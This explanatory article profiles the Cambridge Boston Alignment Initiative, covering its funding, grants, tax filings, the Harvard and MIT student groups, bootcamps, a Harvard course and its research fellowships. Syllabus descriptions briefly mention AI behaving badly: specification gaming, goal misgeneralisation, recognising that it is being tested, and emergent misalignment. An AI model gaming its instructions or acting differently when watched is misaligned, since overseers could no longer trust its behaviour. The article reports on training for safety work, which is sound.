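# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and AI safety training at Harvard and MIT

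## What CBAI is, how it began and who pays for it

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that helps students and early-career researchers move into AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment, the part of the field CBAI is named after, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. CBAI supports two student groups, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). It has also run its own summer research fellowship since 2025.

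Most of this is field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in a field rather than doing its research directly. Field-builders often think in terms of a talent pipeline, the steps that take a newcomer from a first reading group to a job. Universities are an obvious place to start one because they gather people with mathematical and programming training who have not yet settled on a career. On its donation page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, CBAI makes the stronger claim that undergraduates and graduate students "can quickly start doing valuable research". If this is true, a student programme produces valuable research while it trains future researchers. Otherwise, its value depends on what participants do years later, which is much harder to measure.

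"Fellowship" refers to two kinds of programme, so a count of "fellows" means little unless the reader knows which kind it covers. The student groups' introductory fellowships are unpaid weekly reading groups that last about eight weeks and include no research project. CBAI's research fellowship is a full-time, paid programme in which each fellow does a project under a mentor. The 2026 edition lasts nine weeks and pays a stipend of $10,000, with free housing for fellows from outside the area, according to the listing *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*.

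### The founding

The Harvard group came first. Students started it in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), the name used in older grant notices. By March 2023 it had 35 Harvard and MIT students, according to Makanaka Nyandoro's article *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* in the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*. In August 2022, before the group had a parent organisation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) recommended $250,000 for a temporary Harvard office. The money went to the charity Centre for Effective Altruism to rent and refurbish the space for one year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*.

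In December 2022 Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and Alexandra Bates announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Its stated aim was to increase the number of talented researchers working to reduce risks from AI by supporting infrastructure, research and outreach around Boston, in governance as well as alignment. The founders were already supporting the Harvard and MIT groups and working on a winter bootcamp in machine learning. For the bootcamp they borrowed a curriculum from Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit.

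The founders argued that Boston was a particularly important place to build a strong community. They wrote that the local community had grown rapidly in the preceding months but still lacked office space, advanced programmes, research, events, and internships and jobs. The announcement explained why they saw work to do in Boston, but it did not compare Boston with other university cities, so it made a weaker case for putting that work ahead of work elsewhere. They were also hiring for full-time posts ranging from operations associate to co-director.

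Levin left within months to work for the funder. Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Trevor Levin*, gives a start date of June 2023. Levin's forum profile, under the name tlevin, lists "formerly co-founder" of CBAI and past roles as director of governance programmes at both student groups and co-president of Harvard's effective altruism group.

### From student support to a research organisation

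CBAI has changed how it describes itself since 2022. Its profile on Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects, lists its services to the Harvard and MIT teams first and its own workshops and projects second (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*). By June 2026, it was calling itself a "nonprofit research organization" in a job advert, *Research Manager, AI Safety*. In another copy of the advert, CBAI summarises its work as original research and fellowship programmes, without mentioning the student groups.

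CBAI still supports the groups, though, and early in 2026 it was advertising for a part-time operations associate to help them alongside its research programmes. The fellowships add to this older work and, by CBAI's own account, are growing fastest. For 2026 it planned to run fellowships in spring, summer and autumn, double the cohort and quadruple the team. The research managers it was hiring, who help fellows plan and finish their projects, would cover biosecurity as well as AI, according to Built In's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

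CBAI's current staff size is unclear. Built In, a jobs site, lists 17 employees, but the same profile says CBAI was founded in 1974, so the figure deserves little trust. The 2024 tax filing is more reliable and shows a small organisation with a mostly unpaid board. Grantable, a company that compiles such filings, lists Jeyapragasan as president, Levin as secretary and Sam Marks as a board member, each working one hour a week unpaid. Annie Barnett was treasurer until June 2024, working 40 hours a week and earning $38,440 for the part-year. Carson Ezell then took over, working five hours a week for $8,143. The officers may have changed since 2024.

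CBAI is a public charity, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. Holdings' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a profile built on official records, dates the exemption ruling to November 2023, almost a year after the founders' announcement.

### How money reaches the student groups

AISST and MAIA have no charitable status of their own. CBAI is their fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers money for them. It uses "Model A", the closest form of fiscal sponsorship, according to Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*.

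Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common forms of fiscal sponsorship. Under Model C, the sponsor accepts a donation and passes it on, under a formal grant agreement, to a project that remains a separate organisation and handles its own legal and financial affairs. Under Model A, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, and its employees and volunteers become the sponsor's. The sponsor owns the project's assets, carries the legal liability and makes the final decision on how the project operates.

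Funding for AISST and MAIA works roughly as follows. Coefficient Giving looks into a proposal and recommends a grant to CBAI for a stated purpose, such as MAIA's operating costs. A legally separate body, often a foundation, pays the money to CBAI. CBAI then holds the money and spends it on the group's behalf rather than transferring it, because under Model A the group is legally part of CBAI. Students can still choose the readings and lead the meetings, but any lease or employment contract has to be in CBAI's name.

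In return, the groups get mostly administrative help, such as the work covered by the operations post of early 2026: running the offices day to day, tracking expenses, arranging retreats and speaker events, and maintaining the websites. The other large item is office space, which two of the grants below specifically mention.

Fiscal sponsors normally charge 10 to 15 per cent of donations under Model A, according to Northeastern University School of Law. On $1,170,000, the largest grant CBAI has received, that would be $117,000 to $175,500. Grantable's listing gives no fee for CBAI. According to the listing, CBAI says fiscal sponsorship is not its speciality, but it takes enquiries from other programmes that fit its mission.

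Because the groups are part of CBAI, its accounts include their income and spending. Its annual budget of about $1.1 million therefore covers the groups as well as CBAI's own programmes.

### The grants

Nearly all of CBAI's publicly recorded grants trace back to Coefficient Giving, which says in its recruitment material that it has directed more than $5 billion since 2014. Much of its advice goes to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and both organizations publish grant notices. The notices for CBAI include those published under Coefficient Giving's former name, Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Two more entries come from copies of Coefficient Giving's data in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* and a companion page.

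| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge; a student research programme at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
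| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space for MAIA | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop of several days for organisers of university groups | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | Funder's grants database |
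| May 2025 | $350,000 | Summer Research Fellowship | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Three-day conference on artificial general intelligence, run by AISST members with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Longterm Wiki |

The entries total $3,767,325. Four of them, worth $2,484,148 or about two thirds of the total, were specifically for one or both student groups, and the March 2023 grant also paid for them in part. By this measure, CBAI mainly supported the Harvard and MIT groups until 2025. The $350,000 for the summer fellowship is the first large grant for a programme that belongs to CBAI alone.

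The latest published grant to CBAI dates from May 2025, so it is unclear who funded its expansion in 2026. The expansion must have added substantially to CBAI's costs, since the advertised salary for one research manager, $100,000 to $145,000, equals 9 to 13 per cent of its total spending in 2024.

### What the tax filings add

In its tax filings, CBAI reported revenue of $1,497,763 and expenses of $1,128,480 for 2023, and revenue of $1,968,408 and expenses of $1,106,851 for 2024. Revenue rose by almost a third while spending stayed nearly flat, and total assets grew from $374,343 to $1,361,474.

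Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* lists nine payments to CBAI, totaling $3,527,084, from three funders' filings for 2023 and 2024: Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($2,399,420), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund ($975,986) and Good Ventures Foundation ($151,678). Silicon Valley Community Foundation is probably not a second large donor alongside Coefficient Giving. It manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which it makes grants recommended by the people who put the money in. Its 2023 payment to CBAI was $550,000, exactly the amount Open Philanthropy recommended for the Harvard group that November.

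The match is looser for 2024, when Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid $1,849,420. The MAIA grant of December 2023 and the joint grant of October 2024 total $1,782,470, or 96 per cent of that. No published grant matches the remaining $66,950; the closest is the $78,000 for the organisers' workshop. Neither the foundation nor the funder states the connection, so it is an inference, strong for 2023 and reasonable for 2024.

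Adding the grants table to the filings would give $7.3 million, about twice what CBAI is likely to have received.

The two records still differ in places. The Action Fund reported $180,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp in 2024, while the funder's database lists $42,807. It also reported two payments in 2023 that don't appear in the table, $38,220 for a workshop for group organisers and $33,620 for "university organizing". Timing, or grants that changed size after approval, may explain some of the differences. Over 2023 and 2024 together, the filings exceed the published grants by about $250,000.

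### Reliance on one funder

If the Silicon Valley money originated with Good Ventures, the filings suggest that CBAI got nearly all its income in 2023 and 2024 from Coefficient Giving. The payments listed under 2023 total $1,345,986. Grantable lists the $151,678 from Good Ventures Foundation under 2024, but if CBAI booked it in 2023, that year's total rises to $1,497,664, which is $99 less than CBAI's entire revenue for the year. The two payments left in 2024 then slightly exceed that year's revenue. Without the Silicon Valley money, the Action Fund and Good Ventures Foundation still account for about a third of revenue over the two years.

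The most obvious risk is that CBAI could run out of money to keep operating. Its assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about 15 months of spending at that year's rate, which is comfortable for a small charity. But much of that money presumably came from the October 2024 grant, which was for the student groups' operating costs, so CBAI could not spend it as it liked. The student groups are also at risk. Northeastern University School of Law warns that a Model A project can suffer if its sponsor gets into financial difficulty, because the sponsor owns the project's assets.

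Coefficient Giving paid for the Harvard office through the Centre for Effective Altruism before CBAI existed, and it could presumably find another sponsor if CBAI failed. AISST and MAIA depend more on Coefficient Giving than on CBAI, which protects them against trouble at CBAI but not against Coefficient Giving deciding to stop its funding. Its grants to CBAI total less than 0.1 per cent of the money it has directed since 2014, so it could easily continue them, but ending them would also barely affect its overall giving.

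CBAI's independence from its funder is harder to judge. The grants went to things the founders had already said they wanted to do, such as bootcamps and support for the student groups, so there is no visible case of the funder changing CBAI's direction. This is limited evidence of independence, because a funder that picks organisations whose aims it shares has little need to interfere. An organisation with one source of income also has good reason not to propose programmes its funder would dislike, and outsiders would not see any programmes CBAI held back for that reason.

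Levin joined the funder in June 2023 and was still listed as CBAI's unpaid secretary in the 2024 filing, so for at least part of that year an officer of the charity worked for the organisation that recommended its grants. Levin was on the AI Governance and Policy team, while most of CBAI's grants came from a different programme, which the later notices call Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The earliest of those grants predate Levin's arrival. Nothing in these sources shows Levin taking part in a decision on a CBAI grant, so the overlap is only a reason to ask how the funder handled it.

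The case for having one funder is mostly practical. Raising money from many donors takes staff time, and in the second half of 2024 CBAI's only paid officer worked five hours a week. A funder that has made eleven grants in 28 months already knows the organisation, and can pay for expenses such as leases that small donors rarely want to cover. Without Coefficient Giving, CBAI might not have found a broader mix of supporters, and might have been smaller or not existed at all. CBAI invites gifts from the public through its donation page and its Manifund profile, but according to the 2023 figures these brought in almost nothing.

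## How the Harvard and MIT student groups recruit and train people

A student might first hear of AISST or MAIA on a class mailing list or from a friend. The student usually then joins a weekly reading group that lasts most of a term. Later stages are membership, a weekend workshop, perhaps a bootcamp between terms, and a first research project. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* is the most detailed account of these stages and includes the organisers' figures and a list of their mistakes. It covers autumn 2022, when a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students grew into two large organisations within three months.

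### Outreach

The organisers looked for students with technical backgrounds. They advertised through degree programmes, related clubs, and the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, adapting the wording to each audience. They also asked well-connected members to recommend the AI safety programmes to their friends, especially by direct message.

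Their messages presented alignment as an interesting and extremely important technical problem, and put less weight on the chance to do good. The organisers thought this pitch worked, and they got more strong applicants than they expected. But they used it together with the personal invitations, so it's impossible to tell from the number of applications which mattered more.

By 2026 the groups' websites put the dangers of AI first. MAIA describes itself as "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI", and AISST's *Our Mission* opens with the aim of reducing catastrophic risks. The emails to computer science students may still have a different emphasis. AISST has also reached people through public events, including a spring 2025 series of talks on AI governance with the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre, according to the centre's *Harvard Student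 Leaders in AI*.

### The introductory fellowship in autumn 2022

Over 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60, or 46 per cent of those who enrolled, were still attending when the organisers wrote their report near the end of term. The average group had shrunk from ten people to four or five, and one commenter on the report wondered whether groups of ten had been too large.

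Two smaller groups on AI governance did much better, keeping 14 of their 15 participants, or 93 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The same commenter suspected that most of the participants were already interested in governance, in which case a bigger intake would probably have had a higher dropout rate.

The organisers adapted their curriculum from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Their main change was to have participants eat, read and talk in the same meeting, whereas groups like this normally set the reading beforehand. The organisers found that people understood the texts better when they weren't rushing to finish them before the meeting, and that discussion improved because everyone had just done the reading.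 The new format took longer, with ten two-hour meetings (20 hours in total) compared with seven 90-minute meetings (10.5 hours) in Ngo's version.

All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organisers believed this improved the discussions and made the programme more credible. If a text was poorly received in the groups that met early in the week, the organisers looked for a clearer one before the later groups met. Sometimes they gave different groups different texts to see which worked better. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the term's programmes. They advised smaller student groups to run one or two core programmes well before adding more.

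Attrition was significantly higher at MIT, although the organisers gave no separate figures for the two universities. They suggested this might be because MAIA had no office, it started later in the term, fewer friends took part together, or MIT students may dislike reading groups. Harvard's group held almost all its meetings in its own office, while MAIA met in different classrooms.

The syllabus may also have driven people away. Many participants most liked the recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. Students who had signed up for interesting technical problems had to wait most of the term for some of the most technical material.

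The organisers also thought they had spent too much effort on beginners. They had planned to put more into teaching machine learning and supporting research, but changed their plans when so many good people applied. MAIA did not run advanced meetings for its committed members until late in the term, and the organisers thought this was one reason it never formed the close community that Harvard had. Poor planning of who did what added stress and led to duplicated work.

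A founder of the University of Southern California's AI safety group suggested in the comments that more coding might help. Students there seemed to prefer the coding assignments in another course, ML Safety Scholars, though it requires machine-learning skills from the start. The founder thought Ngo's course made a better case that AI could threaten humanity, a claim many of the group's members still doubted. One of the Harvard and MIT organisers replied that they had not considered ML Safety Scholars and probably should have.

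### The introductory fellowships in 2026

The format is largely the same as in 2022. Both groups still run weekly two-hour meetings during term, with free food and no homework, but the fellowship now lasts eight weeks instead of ten. The main differences are in who can join, according to MAIA's *Get Involved*, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* and AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*.

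| Fellowship | Background | Who takes part | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA, AI Safety Fundamentals | None necessary; machine-learning experience is a plus | Anyone, with preference for MIT students | No acceptance rate given |
| AISST, technical | Basic machine learning | Mainly Harvard students and postdocs | About half of over 100 applicants |
| AISST, policy | None necessary; policy experience helps | Students of law, policy, business, science and other subjects | About half of over 100 applicants |

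AISST's acceptance figures may be out of date. Its technical fellowship page invites applications for spring 2026 but lists no past runs after autumn 2023.

MAIA's groups still have about ten fellows each, now with two facilitators. In summer the fellowship moves online, with about six fellows and one facilitator per group. The syllabus in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts with self-paced lessons on machine learning and a session on how fast AI is improving. It then turns to outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a goal that matches what people want, and inner alignment, the problem of getting the system to adopt that goal. A session on threats covers bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and the gradual loss of human influence. The rest covers AI monitoring and control, interpretability, governance and careers.

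Interpretability still comes late in the course, seventh of nine topics, although the 2022 organisers wanted to move it earlier. Two other favourites from 2022 come sooner. Specification gaming, where a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, is part of the third topic, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system pursues the wrong goal in new situations, is part of the fourth. MAIA also updates the syllabus from term to term. Between spring and summer 2026, it added evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

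Governance training has grown from two small groups in 2022 into a regular programme. By summer 2024, AISST was offering a policy fellowship alongside its technical one (*2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston*, 2024). Participants discuss questions such as how well US export controls on computer chips have worked, and how far the US should try to stay ahead of China or cooperate with it on safety. MAIA refers its students to this fellowship, and they can also take a technical one. BASIS, another university group, drew on AISST's syllabus for a policy fellowship in 2025.

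### Membership and weekend workshops

Membership is for people who want to stay involved after the reading group. AISST generally expects applicants to have finished one of its introductory fellowships and warns of "a high bar". It has separate technical and policy applications. MAIA also accepts equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research. Its application takes about an hour, and the executive board considers each applicant individually. Applicants must live in the Boston area but don't have to be MIT students.

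Members of both groups can use an office at any hour, discuss new research every week and meet visiting researchers. MAIA also provides computing power and hires teaching assistants for ARENA, a practical machine-learning course for people who want to do safety research. These resources give experienced students much of what the 2022 organisers felt they had neglected. The organisers also credited the Harvard office with many more conversations between members and newcomers.

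Each term the two groups hold a joint weekend workshop for students, professors and people who work in AI safety. Participants have built transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch and tried to reproduce published results. AISST invites all its members, and introductory fellows have also taken part.

Two retreats in autumn 2022 drew 85 different people, including mentors, facilitators and guests from organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as well as students. The organisers thought the retreats had been unusually effective because several participants at each one said afterwards that they were much more likely to work in AI safety. This is weak evidence of a change in career, since many of those attending were already among the keenest students and people often feel most enthusiastic just after a weekend like this. The commenter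 who questioned the size of the reading groups also asked whether smaller, more selective retreats would have let people get to know each other better.

### Bootcamps

Someone can finish the reading group without ever having trained a model. The bootcamps, held outside term, teach the programming skills needed for research. The student groups and CBAI organised the first one for January 2023, for current students who were interested in AI safety but had little machine learning experience. It was modelled on Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which, according to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, had first run a year earlier with 28 participants, several of whom were soon working full-time on alignment.

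The later bootcamp is CAMBRIA, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment, which MAIA and CBAI run together. It follows the ARENA curriculum and aims to teach people to reproduce machine-learning papers in code. A participant's review, *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, describes three intense weeks for 20 people, most from leading US universities and others from as far away as Australia and Vietnam. They worked in pairs and wrote almost all the exercise code without help from language models, but could use them freely for the final project. The reviewer praised the teaching assistants and recommended the course "wholeheartedly", but found the material too compressed, especially the final project, and thought it was easy to get lost in details of the code. One commenter agreed with the reviewer.

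CAMBRIA may have expanded beyond Massachusetts. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, a third-party listing, shows a three-week cohort in New York in July 2026. Much less is public about the cybersecurity bootcamp that CBAI received money for in 2024. The grant records give its cost but not its syllabus or attendance.

Machine-learning skills are just as useful for making AI more powerful as for making it safer, so a bootcamp could train people who go on to speed up AI development. One of the 2022 organisers discussed this risk in the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Any course on AI attracts some people who are excited about the technology and care little about safety, and the organiser thought many applicants to the groups' research programme were like this. The organiser was partly content with that, because it gave the groups a chance to persuade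 people who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI more powerful, but did not want to teach machine learning to people who would do that work regardless. The introductory fellowship helped by spending several weeks on safety first, so that people with no interest in it could leave before the technical part. The organiser did not expect most of the technical part to advance capabilities anyway.

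This defence is reasonable for the reading group but weaker for the bootcamps, which teach general machine-learning skills. CAMBRIA's only listed prerequisites are Python and introductory linear algebra, so a student can apply without first spending weeks on safety material. Selectors can still ask applicants about their motives, but applicants know what answer the selectors want. The organisers' plan to introduce technical material earlier would also weaken the filter in the reading group, because fewer uninterested students would leave before reaching that material. Neither the organiser nor the other commenters had figures on how many participants later went into capabilities work, so the size of the problem is unknown.

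### First research projects

In autumn 2022 the groups paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance. An organiser estimated that there were six to ten projects, with one to three students on each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The programme did not start until late October, and most students got little research done that term.

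The organiser thought the main benefit was learning to do research, except in a few cases where a student was essentially helping with a mentor's existing project. The organiser even told some students beforehand that their results would probably not be useful for alignment. This first attempt therefore gives little support to CBAI's claim that students can quickly start doing valuable research, although a few weeks in one term is hardly a fair test. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023 the Harvard group's projects included new ways to detect unusual behaviour in AI systems and an attempt to find which parts of a system cause a particular behaviour.

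Mentors were scarce. The organiser thought an hour a week with a mentor was plenty, but advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning instead of running projects. A badly supervised project can frustrate students and put them off the field. CBAI now offers more intensive supervision through its paid research fellowship.

### Harvard's course for credit

Since autumn 2025, students have also been able to study AI safety for credit. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, teaches CS 2881R, a graduate-level course that MIT students can take through cross-registration. The course is much harder to get into than the reading groups. Applicants need university-level machine learning and a good grasp of proofs and probability (Barak, *CS 2881R*, 2025). They also had to complete "Homework Zero", which Barak attached to the *AI Safety Course Intro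 Blog* (2025).

For their assignment, applicants reproduced a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching fellow, reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. The class had 65 to 69 students, depending on the source, about a quarter as many.

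Students had one long class a week. For the midterm they reproduced one of five safety papers with a small change, such as trying a different model, and at the end of the course they wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Most weeks a volunteer group also ran an experiment related to the lecture. Barak allowed and encouraged students to use AI tools and expected more ambitious projects in return, which is nearly the opposite of CAMBRIA's approach to its exercises. The head teaching fellow liked replication because it is hard to do and easy to check, but worried that AI tools might soon make it too easy. Coding tools have improved in the year since, so that worry is presumably more pressing now.

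Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall, compared with a department average of 3.99, in the official evaluation by Harvard (2025). Only 35 people answered that question, and all of them had wanted to take the course enough to do homework to get in. In comments, students asked for more technical depth and an earlier start on final projects. Barak had also worried about depth, and called the course a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*.

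Barak's job at OpenAI creates a conflict of interest, which the course page discloses. Barak found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI than from elsewhere, but also brought in researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. One reader of the head teaching fellow's account objected that OpenAI openly wants to develop AI that can improve itself, and feared that courses like this would dismiss the dangers. Another reader thought the arrangement acceptable if Barak made clear how controversial it is to work for such a company. The 2025 course had a lecture on self-improving AI, but students wanted more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge disputed claims. The objection therefore has some merit, even if nobody steered the discussion.

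The course ran again in autumn 2026, with lectures on cyberattacks, the economics of AI and, again, self-improvement. Student notes on Barak's blog (2026) show that the class included second-year undergraduates and students taking joint engineering and business degrees. The course and the clubs overlap somewhat. One of the students who wrote *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* was helping to run AISST while taking the class in 2025. The course and the clubs may also come to share a funder, because a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving responded to the head teaching fellow's account by offering possible help with administrative costs to other universities that want to run the course.

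## How the research fellowships work

CBAI's research fellows work full-time in an office in Harvard Square, while students in the reading groups who do research do it alongside their classes.

### Selection

For summer 2026, applicants filled in a general form and then had a 15-minute interview with CBAI. Applicants to the technical streams then took a code screening, and some mentors also set a question or test task. The last step was an interview with the mentor (Ogar, *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, 2026). CBAI's research managers also review and interview candidates.

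The process has become more demanding since CBAI's summer 2025 call, which listed three steps and no code screening. The short interview now comes before the test or code screening, reversing the order in the spring 2026 call. This takes more staff time, because CBAI interviews some people who would have failed the test, but fewer applicants take a test without getting a place.

Each fellow works with a mentor, so a good applicant can still be turned down if no suitable mentor has room. For the spring round, CBAI's website listed the qualifications each mentor wanted and the projects that interested them. CBAI reviewed applications as they arrived, which favoured people who applied early.

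CBAI's calls for applications don't give the number of applicants, so its acceptance rate is unknown. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes in the field accept 3 to 10 per cent of applicants. If CBAI is typical, a round with 30 places would attract 300 to 1,000 applicants.

### Who can apply

The fellowship is open to undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and recent graduates aged 18 or over. The main restriction is that fellows must have the right to work in the United States, because CBAI does not sponsor visas. International students at US universities can use Optional Practical Training or Curricular Practical Training, which let them work temporarily in their field of study.

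This excludes most students at universities abroad. By contrast, MATS, the largest technical AI safety research programme, sponsors visas for people who come to Berkeley, and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, covers visa costs, according to Larkin. CBAI avoids a lot of paperwork and delay, but it selects from a smaller pool, made up largely of people already at American universities.

### What mentors and research managers do

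Fellows and their mentors decide what to research, and the mentors spend one to two hours a week with each fellow.

According to its job advert, CBAI expects research managers to meet fellows often, suggest literature, help with debugging and experimental design, and agree clear objectives with the mentors. This takes about 70 per cent of a manager's time. The rest goes on the wider programme, including reading groups, workshops, speaker events and a weekly briefing on developments in the field.

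Suppose a fellow wants to test a new method for detecting deception in language models. A mentor who works on deception may know that another group has already tried the method, or see that the test would give the same result for an honest model. A manager could easily miss both problems, but is more likely than the mentor to notice that the fellow has been stuck on a bug for four days, that the experiments will take twelve weeks instead of nine, or that the fellow has misunderstood what the mentor wants.

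A fellow is worst off when their mentor is busy and their manager specialises in something else. CBAI looks for managers who can give useful feedback outside their own expertise, but that is easier with a muddled argument than with a badly chosen research question, which managers also have no authority to change.

CBAI judges managers by what their fellows achieve, such as papers and jobs at leading labs. This gives managers a good reason to help fellows finish, but it could also make them favour low-risk projects that will produce a paper quickly. CBAI also asks managers to push fellows to be more rigorous, which may offset some of this pressure.

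At least one manager is also an active researcher. Claudio Mayrink Verdun has a doctorate in mathematics and electrical engineering and studies subjects including interpretability and safeguards for AI agents, according to MIT FutureTech's *Claudio Mayrink Verdun*. Verdun's *mentorship* also lists leading technical development at AISST, teaching the ARENA course at MAIA and mentoring for SPAR, a remote research programme. A manager with this background can catch some of the mistakes that a mentor would otherwise have to catch, but has many other people to help.

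### The four tracks

CBAI described its spring 2026 fellowship as covering technical and governance research. For summer 2026 it offered four tracks.

The technical AI safety track includes interpretability, alignment, formal verification, multi-agent safety and scalable oversight. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Multi-agent safety is about what can go wrong when several AI systems interact, and scalable oversight is about how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

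The governance track is about policy, regulation and international coordination. Technical governance covers policy problems that also require technical knowledge, such as evaluating models, setting standards and using control over computer chips to influence who can build powerful AI (compute governance). For example, a governance fellow might ask whether governments should require safety tests before a model's release, while a technical governance fellow might work out what the tests should measure.

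The fourth track, the economics of transformative AI, covers the effects of advanced AI on growth, productivity and jobs. It also includes industrial strategy and market concentration, so it overlaps with governance.

Catherine Simons, a CBAI research fellow at MIT FutureTech, worked on a governance project, contributing to a review of measures to reduce AI risks and of how organisations respond to those risks, according to MIT FutureTech's *Catherine Simons*. Simons took a degree in Russian and Eurasian studies and researched free expression at the writers' organisation PEN America before starting a master's in computer science. Simons's cohort is unclear, but the example shows that CBAI has taken people who came to AI from other fields.

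CBAI supported economics research before it had a fellowship. According to Aguirre's *CV*, Aguirre was a research assistant at CBAI from October 2023 to March 2024, working for C. Siegmann, an MIT doctoral student in economics, to analyse the AI supply chain from chipmakers to AI labs. Aguirre published a paper on the same industry in 2024. During the assistantship, Aguirre was an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo and presumably worked from Brazil. A student in the same position today would need a US work permit to join the in-person fellowship.

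### How the cohorts compare

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Ten weeks, 2 February to 10 April | Nine weeks, 8 June to 10 August |
| Advertised places | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | 30, according to a third-party listing |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Stipend per week | About $920 | $800 | About $1,110 |
| Housing | Provided, or up to $2,500 a month | Provided | Provided for fellows from outside Cambridge |
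| Computing support | Included, amount not given | Up to $10,000 each | Up to $10,000 each |
| Extension | None advertised; CBAI later funded one to four months for some fellows | Up to four months | Up to six months |
| Main source | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Ogar |

The table counts places, so fewer people may have taken part. The figure of 30 comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), which dates from late April, before the fellows arrived. The figure matches CBAI's plan to double the cohort but doesn't confirm that 30 people came.

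The table may overstate the housing offered in spring 2026. CBAI promised housing without conditions, but *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)*, an AI-written summary of the programme, says it was only for fellows from outside the area.

Weekly pay fell in spring 2026, because CBAI offered the same stipend for a longer programme, and then rose by 39 per cent in summer. It is still below the $1,250 a week that Larkin lists for MATS. MATS also provides $2,000 a week for computing, compared with a maximum of about $1,110 a week at CBAI in summer 2026. But CBAI's maximum of $10,000 per fellow buys a lot of access to commercial models and rented processors for one person's project, and governance fellows may need very little of it.

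The longer extensions may matter more than the higher stipend. Nine weeks is a short time to learn a subject, run experiments and write a paper, especially for someone who has never done research. A fellow who gets the full six-month extension has about four times as long in total.

### What a place costs

Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship* lists a $350,000 grant for summer 2025, the only published grant for a particular cohort. That is about $23,300 for each of the 15 places. The stipend is $8,000, and housing costs up to $5,000, at $2,500 a month for two months. This leaves at least $10,300 per place, or $155,000 in total, for meals, computing, events and staff.

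The true cost could be higher, because the grant may not have been the whole budget, or lower, if CBAI used some of the money for extensions or had some left over. The cost per fellow also depends on how many people came. With 12 fellows, the grant would come to about $29,200 each.

Summer 2026 was probably much more expensive. Stipends for 30 fellows would cost $300,000, nearly as much as the entire 2025 grant. If every fellow also used the full computing allowance, stipends and computing would come to $600,000, more than half of CBAI's total spending in 2024.

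### What Boston adds

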